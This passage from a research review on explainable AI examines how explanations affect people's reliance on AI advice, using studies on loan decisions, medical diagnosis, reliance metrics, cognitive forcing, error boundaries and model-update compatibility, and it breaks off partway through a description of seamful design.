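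Many of the 109 papers without a human study argued that one was unnecessary. Some described their method as explainable by design, and others pointed to its ordinary language or short explanations. Some of the 128 studies were weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and several had only two or three experts. Some asked little more than "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" or compared the new explanation with an obviously bad one.

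### How many participants a study needs

Two or three experts can point out a confusing label, but they can't show that an explanation improves decisions. Suppose loan officers decide correctly 70% of the time, and a bank hopes that an explanation will raise this to 75%. It wants a study with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. It also accepts the usual 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. The number of decisions it needs in each group is approximately:

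n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.70)² ≈ 1,250

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket reflects how much individual decisions vary. The formula divides by the square of the improvement, so detecting a small improvement takes a very large number of decisions. If the bank expected a rise to 80%, about 290 decisions per group would be enough.

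The formula assumes that the decisions are independent, as they would be if 1,250 people in each group made one decision each. Recruiting 53 people and asking each for 24 decisions would probably violate this assumption, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. A cautious officer tends to be cautious in every case, and someone who misreads one chart will probably misread the next. If every officer were either always right or always wrong, 24 decisions from one officer would be no more informative than one.

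A standard correction multiplies the required number of decisions by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of decisions per person and *ρ* is the correlation between two decisions by the same person. With 24 decisions per person and a modest correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 3.3. The bank then needs about 4,125 decisions per group, or 172 people instead of 53.

This affects one of Buçinca and colleagues' results. People were right 68% of the time with the AI's recommendation alone and 74% with an explanation as well, a difference the paper reports as statistically significant. However, judging from the reported statistics, the test appears to have treated all 2,016 decisions by 84 people as independent. Only 19 of those people saw recommendations without explanations, so the evidence that explanations improved accuracy is weaker than it looks. The comparison between similar meals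 and ingredients avoids the problem, because each participant saw both and the test compared people with themselves. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues dealt with it through a statistical model that allows for each person's tendency to guess high or low.

### Simulated users

Studies of this size are slow and expensive, so some researchers want to use software in place of participants during early testing. One approach trains an ordinary machine-learning model to reproduce people's answers, and another asks a language model how helpful an explanation would be. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, object that these methods imitate people's answers but not how people reach them. CoAX is a cognitive model, a program that imitates the steps of a person's reasoning, including forgetting.

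The researchers first watched 20 undergraduates think aloud as they guessed how an AI would classify examples such as wines, each described by five measurements. Some students saw attributions, shown as bars pointing towards one answer or the other, and all of these students added up the bars, at least roughly. Others saw only how important each measurement was, not which answer it pointed towards, and their methods varied. Some looked at the most important measurements and recalled similar wines. Some wrongly looked for patterns in the importance scores alone, and some gave up on the explanation.

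CoAX turns these strategies into calculations. In the strategies that rely on memory, the program compares the new wine with those it has seen and gives each remembered wine a weight:

weight = e^(−αd) / √t

Here *d* is how different the two wines are, *α* is how sensitive the person is to differences, and *t* is the time since she saw the remembered wine. If she remembers two equally similar wines and saw one four times as long ago as the other, the older memory has half the weight, so the program gives the label of the wine she saw more recently a probability of two thirds. It ignores memories that have faded below a threshold.

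Bin Rawshan and colleagues then collected guesses about wines, incomes and types of forest from 335 people online. They found the strategy and settings that best matched each person's guesses, and used these to create simulated participants. The average accuracy of the simulated participants closely followed that of the real ones, with a correlation of 0.988.

This result is less impressive because the researchers compared the simulation with the same people they had used to build it. A harder test would be to predict how new people respond to an explanation that was not used to build it. CoAX matched individual guesses more closely than three ordinary machine-learning models. But when people saw attributions, two of the three did better than CoAX on a score that penalises a model for having more adjustable settings.

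The task also limits what the simulation can stand in for. A person who sees the attribution bars can often work out the AI's answer by adding them up, without learning how it treats wine. With the attributions removed, between 32% and 65% of the sessions, depending on the dataset, still fitted the adding-up strategy. In most of the others, people seemed to rely on a few measurements they thought mattered. People who had practised with explanations still tended to do better than people who had never seen any, so they had learned something. A simulatability test that leaves the explanation on the screen cannot distinguish this learning from adding up the bars.

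Bin Rawshan and colleagues did not test CoAX on real decisions, trust, satisfaction or expert users. They did use it to simulate conditions they had not tested on people, such as examples with more measurements. With attributions on the screen, the simulated participants became better at predicting the AI as the number of measurements rose to nine, although the real participants had never seen more than five. In the apartment experiments, however, real people were worst at predicting the model when they could see all eight parts of its calculation. The tasks differ, since adding up bars to choose between two labels is easier than estimating a price from a formula, so the simulated result may still hold for people. Bin Rawshan and colleagues present their simulated results as hypotheses that researchers should test on people before drawing conclusions.

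## When people accept or reject an AI system's advice

In the car loan case, the bank's model gives the loan officer a score, and he has to decide whether to act on it. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) describe appropriate reliance as following a recommendation if and only if it is correct, and observe that people often fail to do this. Researchers can apply this standard only when they know the correct answers. The loan officer does not know them, so he needs some other way to tell good advice from bad.

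### Two ratios

Counting how often people follow advice does not reveal whether they follow it at the right times. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed measuring two things separately. Participants answer a question alone, see the AI's advice and then answer again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the two ratios as formulas, which in words are:

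relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Suppose the loan officer reviews 100 old applications whose outcomes the bank already knows. He is right about 70 of them on his own, and the model is right about 80.

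| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer right at first | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Officer wrong at first | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If his relative AI reliance is 0.75, he switches to the right answer in 15 of the 20 cases where only the model was right. If his relative self-reliance is 0.40, he keeps the right answer in 4 of the 10 cases where only he was right. Assume that he never changes his mind when the model agrees with him. His final score is then:

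60 + (0.75 × 20) + (0.40 × 10) = 79

The model improved his decisions, but the bank would have got 80 right by following the model every time. With perfect reliance he would have got 90. *Complementary performance* means that a person and a system together do better than either does alone, which here would require at least 81 correct decisions.

The score of 79 also equals the model's 80, plus the 4 mistakes he prevented, minus the 5 times he rejected good advice. A person improves on a more accurate system only if they prevent more mistakes than they introduce.

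Now suppose the bank adds an explanation that makes the model more persuasive, and the officer's ratios change to 0.90 and 0.10. He accepts right advice in 18 cases instead of 15, but resists wrong advice in only one case instead of four. He still scores 79, although he catches fewer of the model's mistakes.

Real explanations can move the two ratios in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that example-based explanations raised relative AI reliance by between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with feature-based explanations. They also lowered relative self-reliance by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. These ranges are wide, so the direction of each effect is better established than its size.

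The self-reliance ratio is imprecise when a model is accurate, because few cases count towards it. The officer had only ten such cases, so one decision changes his ratio by 0.10. To calculate either ratio, researchers also have to ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, and giving that answer may change how they treat the advice.

### Better than people, worse than the better of the two

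In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of more than 100 experiments to compare people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The combinations did worse, with a Hedges' *g* of −0.23. This measure divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of scores, so that results from different tasks can go on one scale. Combining the two improved on people's performance when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

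Most of those systems came before generative AI. The same researchers then built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments, extracts their results and updates the analysis automatically. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
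| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The loan officer's results follow the same pattern. His 79 with the model's advice is better than his 70 without it, but worse than the model's 80 alone. If the law requires a person to decide, the bank should check whether the advice improves his decisions. If the bank could let the model decide alone, it should also check whether involving him improves on the model's results.

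There is less evidence for the second comparison in 2026 than the number of papers suggests, because only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also measured the AI alone. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. The researchers themselves checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they acknowledge is too few to establish how often the agents made mistakes.

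People and AI did better when they divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. People also gained more over working alone when the AI explained itself. That doesn't settle the case for explanations, because if an AI is right more often than its users, anything that makes them accept more of its advice will raise their accuracy. The loan officer would improve from 79 to 80 by giving up his own judgement entirely. The experiments with explanations may also have differed from the rest in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues present these findings as ideas for new experiments.

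### Explanations can make bad advice more persuasive

Many earlier studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, for example, Bansal and colleagues put people's accuracy alone at only 46% and the AI's at 75%, so participants could hardly have done better than by always agreeing with the AI.

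Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks and examples on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. On the reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time, and participants earned a bonus only if they were right more than 90% of the time, so they could not earn it by copying the AI. All participants who had the AI's help saw its answer and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer to a logic question.

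On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, which is better than either people or the AI alone. When they also saw highlighted words, they were right 88% of the time. People working with the AI also did better than either alone on the other two tasks, but explanations did not produce a detectable improvement over showing the AI's confidence on any of the three.

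The averages combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer tended to help people when the AI was right and harm them when it was wrong. The explanations made the AI's advice more persuasive whether or not it was correct.

Book reviews were an exception, with explanations raising people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone had judged those reviews correctly, so the AI's mistakes were probably obvious. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing a few such mistakes.

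The researchers also tried an adaptive explanation, which highlighted only the evidence for the AI's answer when the AI was confident, but added evidence for the opposite answer when it was less sure. As they had hoped, people agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but they did not become more accurate overall. The AI was still right on 18 of the 25 beer reviews where it was less confident, so a participant who distrusted it on these reviews would have rejected more right answers than wrong ones.

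These experiments test what an explanation adds to a confidence figure, and explanations might matter more in a system without one. The participants were also online workers with little at stake. Still, more recent studies in other settings have found much the same thing.

iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes one in which people screened real entries to a social-impact competition run through MIT Solve. Recommendations from a language model improved their decisions when the model gave no reasons. When it added a written explanation, people followed it more often and challenged its mistakes less, and their decisions did not improve.

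In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

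### Doctors and biased or mistaken models

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it. Medical training does not remove this tendency. A doctor who sees that an AI system has suggested pneumonia may look for signs of it on the X-ray and stop when she finds one.

An explanation might keep a doctor from following bad advice by showing that the model relied on the wrong information. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with a biased model and reported in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023 that explanations did not reliably protect clinicians from being misled.

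In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnoses. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The AI was right in 73% of cases, so a hospital that looked only at average accuracy would give the benefit almost three times as much weight as the harm. If the model became less accurate after installation, for example because the mix of patients changed, the same explanations could do more harm than good.

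### Explanations that people can check

One reply to these results is that most of the explanations gave people little reason to examine them. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues treat checking as work that people do when it seems worth the effort. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a review of research on resisting bad AI advice, their five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task without it.

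Some explanations of an AI's advice are easier to check than others. Finding a way through a large maze takes a long time, for example, but if an AI draws its route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. A three-paragraph argument about the best route might take as long to check as solving the maze, so many people would accept the answer without reading the argument.

Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* uses this idea to explain the earlier failures. People can easily judge for themselves whether a film review is positive, so an explanation saves them no effort. In harder tasks, the explanations were often as difficult to understand as the task itself. Explanations are therefore most useful when a task is hard but its answer is easy to check. A researcher quoted in the article says developers have few techniques that meet this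 condition and may need to build some.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations help when they let the user verify that the answer is right (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2024). An explanation can be quick to read without doing this. A bar chart that attributes the refusal of the nurse's loan to her employment record takes the loan officer a few seconds to read, but it gives him nothing he can check, whereas a note about her four months without pay does.

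The officer can verify the facts that went into the score, but not the prediction itself, because nobody yet knows whether the nurse will repay. Many decisions on which people want AI advice depend on predictions like this, such as which patients will return to hospital or which job applicants will do well. Fok and Weld's argument is most useful when the answer already exists and a person can recognise it, as with a maze or a factual question.

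Recognising wrong advice may take knowledge that the person lacks. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, gave 200 people easy and hard decisions to make online. Feature-based explanations reduced overreliance on the AI for the easy decisions but not for the hard ones. This fits the book-review results, where explanations helped people reject mistakes that most of them could see. It fits less well with the view that explanations add nothing to easy tasks. People who can do a task may still accept advice without thinking, and an explanation might remind them to look at the evidence.

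The parts of a language model's answer that help people most may not reflect how the model reasoned. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched people use a language model to answer factual questions, then ran an experiment with 308 participants, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. People relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can check an answer against its sources, and they can tell from a contradiction that at least one statement is false, even if the explanation has nothing to do with how the model produced the answer.

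*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also distinguishes evidence from explanations. Participants who used the underlying evidence in their decisions reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations reported relying more. These are correlations, and people may have turned to the evidence because they already distrusted the AI. Still, a designer who wants people to check advice should probably make the evidence at least as easy to open as the explanation.

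### Picture puzzles and logic questions

Whether an explanation helps may also depend on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared LSAT logic questions with RAVEN matrices, picture puzzles in which a grid of shapes follows hidden rules and the solver chooses the missing shape.

In their first study, 27 master's students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing its explanation.

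| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The answer made people more accurate but not more confident. The explanation made them more confident but not more accurate.

A second study gave 100 students ten difficult puzzles each, and the AI was right on six of them. Students without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while the four groups with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. One of these four groups saw only the AI's answer, and the others also saw a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability that the AI gave to each option. The researchers could not detect a difference between the four groups' scores.

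When the AI was wrong, students with written explanations found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw probabilities. Each group had only 20 people, and the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. An earlier version of the paper, by Cohen, Feng and Bloch, described a "Persuasion Paradox" and claimed that written explanations substantially reduced people's ability to recover from the AI's errors on these puzzles, but the revised version no longer makes that claim. The result does not establish that explanations did harm, but it is a good reason to run a larger study.

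Explanations worked much better in the third study, in which 80 students each answered ten LSAT questions. The AI was again right on six of the ten.

| What students saw | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
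| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the language model's explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. Explanations should have this effect, but Bansal and colleagues had not found it on questions of the same kind. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit LSAT questions because those questions are themselves written arguments, whereas readers have to translate a verbal account of a puzzle back into shapes. On this view, a bad argument for a wrong LSAT answer may contain a gap that the reader can find.

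There are other possible reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 wrote those for the LSAT logic questions, and newer models have since replaced both. The probabilities were also less informative on the LSAT, where the AI was often very confident in wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes.

There are two reasons for caution about the LSAT result. The paper gives exactly the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for the correction of wrong answers, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake. Also, no group answered the LSAT questions without AI. The 72.5% is higher than the AI's 60%, but without knowing how the students would have done alone, we can't confirm that this was complementary performance. Even in the best group, students left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

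### Deciding before seeing the advice

Better explanations don't help people who don't read them. *Cognitive forcing* is meant to make people think about the advice by changing when they receive it or what they must do first. For example, a system might make a loan officer record his own decision before seeing the score, make him wait for the score, or show it only if he asks.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, forcing people to think reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, in tasks made up of separate decisions. The method is appealing because it works with any model and does not depend on a faithful explanation.

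Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied doctors whose AI was malfunctioning. They call their 48 participants physicians, although 37.5% were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 heartbeat recordings and classified them as normal or abnormal. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests.

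They then made its advice progressively worse. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's advice before they heard each recording. The other half had to classify each recording first and could change their answer after seeing the advice. If cognitive forcing worked, the second group should have caught more of the AI's errors.

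Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who saw the advice first were right 65% of the time, compared with 52% for those who decided first. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so every wrong answer agreed with its bad advice. Participants who decided first therefore still ended up agreeing with the AI on almost half of the recordings.

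Many of them must have abandoned a correct answer. In the group that answered before seeing the advice, the accuracy of first answers stayed about the same throughout the experiment. From the second block onwards, these participants would have done better to keep their first answers.

In the first block, participants relied too little on the AI. It was right 90% of the time, but with its help they were right only 81% of the time, so they had rejected good advice. In the same session, these participants also relied too much on the AI when it performed badly.

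Few people noticed that the AI had become less reliable. Only 12.5% mentioned it without prompting, and only 37.5% did so when the researchers asked about changes in the system.

The experiment is better evidence that cognitive forcing failed to help than that it made things worse. The gap of 12.5 points in the last block is large, but scores varied widely. A simple test based on the reported averages and spreads gives roughly a one in eleven chance of a gap that large if the two groups were alike. Everyone also saw the blocks in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline. The researchers cannot separate the effect of the wrong advice from that of the mismatched pictures. A real clinic would also offer more information about the patient, but more distractions.

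Buçinca and colleagues' positive result is compatible with this one. A person who has committed to an answer still needs a reason to prefer it when the AI disagrees. In the heart-sound experiment, participants could replay the recording, but they heard the same ambiguous sound again, and the conflicting advice came from a system that was supposedly 96% accurate. A doctor who believed that figure and doubted her own hearing would be sensible to change her mind, and making her think first would not show her that the figure no longer held.

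Other results are mixed too. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. The forcing methods worked especially badly for people who do not much enjoy thinking hard. The paper also describes an experiment in which the AI gave some people only part of a solution and left them to work out the rest. These people relied on wrong answers less than people who received no explanation, but more than people who saw the whole solution and could check it.

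### What users' intuition adds

People who reject bad advice often start from intuition, a judgement whose reasons they can't spell out. A person can sense that an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms is odd before she has looked at the model's calculation. Most participants also had to rely on intuition when they judged the book reviews, and it helped them on the reviews the AI got wrong.

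People rely more on their intuition when they feel sure of it. In the puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, students whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to its answer 82% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 36% of the time when it was highest. Relying on confidence in this way helps only if people are more confident when they are right. These figures don't distinguish well-informed students from stubborn ones.

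Bad advice can also weaken the confidence that people need to resist it. In the heart-sound experiment, participants became less confident in their first answers as the AI became less reliable, although those answers were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that disagreeing with the AI led participants to doubt themselves more than they doubted the AI. They offer this explanation tentatively because the experiment was not designed to test it.

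Explanations carry a related risk when a person knows something the model does not. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports that showing people a language model's reasoning made them trust it more and use less of what only they knew. The loan officer may know that the nurse's hospital gives unpaid leave and takes its staff back afterwards. If the model gives five sensible reasons for refusing the loan, the list may look complete, and he may not think to add this fact, which favours approval.

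However, a bank should not simply tell its officers to trust their instincts. An officer may have a bad feeling about an applicant because of her neighbourhood, and may be as confident in it as in his knowledge of hospital leave. Putting the intuition into words makes it possible to tell knowledge from prejudice. The officer can check a claim such as "her employer gives unpaid leave", and a colleague could challenge a prejudice such as "people from there don't pay".

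*Explaining Too Much?* (2026), a study of the reasoning that language models display, recommends asking users for their own reasoning first and suggests that reading the model's reasoning is unlikely to teach them when to rely on it. Participants in the heart-sound experiment recorded only a verdict and a confidence rating, not what they had heard. A doctor who had written "whooshing sound between the first and second beats" would have had something specific to listen for when the AI called the heart normal. A trial could test whether recording reasons helps by asking one group of doctors for only a verdict and another for a verdict and their reasons, then comparing how many correct first answers each group abandoned.

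## Explaining failures and unexpected behaviour to users

Whether an AI's output is wrong is a separate question from whether it surprises the user. Most of the doctors who listened to heartbeats with help from a malfunctioning AI did not notice that its advice had become worse, because a wrong "normal" verdict looked the same as a correct one. Passengers in a self-driving car notice every hard stop, including those the car was right to make.

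A *failure* is an output or action that is wrong by the standard of the task. *Unexpected behaviour* contradicts the user's mental model, whether or not it is wrong.

| | Expected | Unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | The car stops at a red light. The passenger needs no explanation. | The car brakes for a child hidden from the passenger by a parked van. She needs to know what the car detected, so that she doesn't override it next time. |
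| **Wrong** | A chatbot's summary of an article includes a point that the article does not make but easily could have. The reader needs a reason to check and something to check against. | The car brakes hard on an empty road. The passenger needs to know whether it is safe to continue, how to get out and whether this will happen again. |

A wrong output that looks normal is the hardest to catch, because nothing prompts the user to ask for an explanation. Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, describe an example from February 2023. A teenage relative of Ehsan's wanted to use ChatGPT for his homework, so Ehsan first tested it on an academic paper that he and Riedl had written. The summary gave invented authors, which he spotted at once. It also said the paper's framework had three dimensions, social, technical and cultural, when it has only the first two. Ehsan almost missed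 this error, although he had helped to devise the framework, and the teenager would have had no chance of noticing it. ChatGPT has changed a great deal since then, but a better model's remaining mistakes are no easier to see.

Users can judge much better when to check a system's output if they know its weaknesses. A birder who knows that the Merlin app can confuse a mockingbird with the species it is imitating will look for the bird before believing the app, even if its answer looks normal.

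### Why behaviour surprises people

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* that people who have no experience of an AI system project their own beliefs onto it and expect it to decide as they would.

In the main experiment, participants saw 89 photographs, each with two possible labels, and predicted which label an image-recognition network had chosen. The network was right on only 30 of the photographs because the researchers had deliberately included many mistakes. Without any explanation, 41 participants predicted in 73% of trials that the network had chosen the correct label. They found the pictures easy and apparently assumed that the network would get them right.

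Another 46 participants also saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the network. The theory describes how such a map changes a person's mind. She considers which part of the picture she would point to if she had to justify each label, and then shifts towards the label whose justification looks more like the map. In mathematical form:

P(label given the map) ∝ P(label) × e^(−λ(1 − s))

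*P(label)* is her expectation before she sees the map, and *s* is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the map and the region she would have marked for that label. The number *λ* sets how quickly a label loses support as the similarity falls.

Suppose the labels are "toaster" and "quill", and she is 70% sure that the network chose "toaster". The map has a similarity of 0.3 to the region she would mark for a toaster and 0.8 to the one she would mark for a quill. If *λ* is 3, "toaster" gets 0.7 × e^(−2.1) ≈ 0.086 and "quill" gets 0.3 × e^(−0.6) ≈ 0.165. She is now 66% sure that the network chose "quill".

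To test the theory, Yang and colleagues asked other people to outline the regions they considered important for each label. Predictions based on these outlines correlated at 0.86 with participants' answers across the photographs. The maps raised the accuracy of people's predictions by about 14 percentage points when the network was wrong, but slightly lowered it when the network was right, because a network sometimes reaches the right answer using a strange part of the picture. On 33 of the 89 photographs, people predicted the network's choice less accurately with the map than without it.

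The 73% is weaker evidence of projection than it may seem, because participants might have believed only that image-recognition software is usually accurate, not that it sees as they do. Testing people with photographs that most of them mislabel would distinguish the two explanations, since someone who projects her own beliefs would expect the AI to make the same mistake. Participants could also usually tell which label was correct, so once a map showed them the network's choice, they knew whether it was wrong. A doctor who is unsure of the diagnosis could not spot a mistake this way.

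If the theory is right, people will expect a system to fail on cases they find hard and succeed on cases they find easy. The loan officer knows the difference between unpaid leave and unemployment, so it may not occur to him that the model could confuse them.

### Learning where a system makes mistakes

Experience can correct these expectations. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn a system's *error boundary*, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. Several of these researchers later ran the experiments with beer reviews and law-school questions.

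Participants played a game in which objects of different shapes, sizes and colours came down a production line, and an AI called Marvin judged whether each was defective. They could accept Marvin's answer or press a button that worked out the correct one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. The researchers had decided at random which kinds of object were defective, so participants could not judge the objects by eye and had to learn when Marvin was wrong to score well.

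For one participant, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. She accepted its answer on a small red circle, lost money and learned to press the button for small red circles. Then she lost money on small blue ones and learned to avoid those, but later slipped up on another red one. She took about 45 rounds to work out that colour was irrelevant, and then played almost perfectly. Her early mental model was *over-fitted*, meaning it covered too few of Marvin's mistakes. An *over-generalised* model covers too many. If she had distrusted Marvin on every small shape, she would have passed up money on small squares.

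On average, participants came closer to perfect play over successive rounds. They earned more when one rule described Marvin's mistakes ("red squares") than when two did ("red squares and small circles"). Their scores were generally lower when the objects had more features, and they learned more easily when the rule held every time. Bansal and colleagues point out that mistakes can seem random to a user who has different information from the model. Two patients may look identical to a doctor, while the model responds to a difference in their records that she never sees.

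The researchers recommend that developers consider how easily users can learn when a model makes mistakes, as well as how often it makes them. A bank might do better with a slightly less accurate model that reliably fails on self-employed applicants than with one whose mistakes follow no pattern, because the loan officer could review those applicants himself.

The game probably makes learning look easier than it is. Each condition had 25 participants, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying. Some of those removed may have tried and failed to learn. Participants also found out immediately whether each decision was right, whereas a loan officer may wait years to see whether a borrower repays and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Researchers also know little about which patterns of error people handle best, and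 *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) describes comparisons between them as rare.

### When an update moves the mistakes

What users have learned about a system's mistakes can become wrong overnight if the developer updates the model. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), introduced a measure of how far an update preserves the answers that users have come to rely on:

compatibility score = cases both models get right ÷ cases the old model got right

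Suppose the bank's old model is right on 80 of 100 applications. The new one is right on 72 of those 80, so its score is 72 ÷ 80 = 0.90. It also corrects 18 of the old model's 20 mistakes, so it is right on 90 applications in total.

The loan officer has learned which 20 applications the old model gets wrong. He decides those himself, gets 15 of them right, and follows the model on the rest. If nobody tells him about the update, he will keep doing this.

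| | Old model | Update with a score of 0.90 | Update with a score of 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the 80 cases the officer leaves to the model | 80 | 72 | 80 |
| Right on the 20 cases he decides himself | 0 | 18 | 10 |
| Model's total | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Officer's total if he keeps his old habits | 95 | 87 | 95 |

The first update makes the model more accurate but the officer's decisions worse. He now accepts eight new mistakes in cases where the model had always been reliable, and he gains nothing from the 18 corrections because he ignores the model in those cases. With the second update, which is just as accurate, he loses nothing by keeping his old habits. His decisions can improve as he discovers that the model has become better at some of the cases he used to decide himself.

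A score of 0.90 has to be compared with the new model's accuracy. If a model is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the old model's, it will on average be right on 90% of the 80 cases that the old model got right. The first update therefore preserves no more of what the officer learned than an unrelated model of the same accuracy would.

Bansal and colleagues showed that a more accurate update can harm the joint performance of people and AI. They also found that standard training did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They propose penalising each new mistake on a case the old model got right during training. Developers can raise the penalty to make the new model more compatible, though this may reduce its accuracy.

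The score counts all new mistakes equally, even though users would catch some of them immediately. It is also hard to apply to a chatbot, whose answers are often partly right. But the problem may well be worse for chatbots, since a company can replace the model behind one without changing anything on the screen.

### Showing users where a system is likely to break

A loan officer who learns a model's weaknesses by accepting bad advice harms applicants in the process. The bank could instead tell him about the weaknesses it already knows. *Seamful design* is the practice of deliberately showing users some of the gaps and uncertainties in a technology so that they can work around them. A classic example is a map of the Wi-Fi signal in a building, which helps people avoid starting a video call in a dead spot.

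The name contrasts with "seamless" design, which hides how a product works to make it easy to use. *PatchLens* (2026) cites Inman and Ribes, who argue that the two are not opposed, since no system reveals everything. Designers always have to choose what to show and what to hide.

*Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to AI. It defines a seam as a mismatch between what developers assumed and the conditions in which people use the system. In its example, an AI system rejects a loan application from Ahmed, an excellent customer with four active loans. The limit was three when the developers last updated the system in 2020, but a change in the regulations raised it to five in 2021.

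Nadia, the loan officer, sees an explanation of how the applicant's details affected the decision, and nothing in it looks odd. The explanation may be faithful, because the model did count the fourth loan against him. But the refusal is wrong because the regulations have changed and the system has not been updated. If Nadia knew that, she could send the application for manual review.

The researchers propose a process for finding seams before they do damage. In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl summarise its three steps, which would work as follows for Nadia's bank:

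1. The team imagines what could go wrong, such as the system refusing good customers.
2. The team asks what it could do to *make* this happen, which turns a vague worry into a concrete problem. One answer is to leave the model alone while the rules change. The team then identifies the stage of development where this could occur and writes down the gap between expectation ("the model applies current rules") and reality ("the rules change faster than the model").
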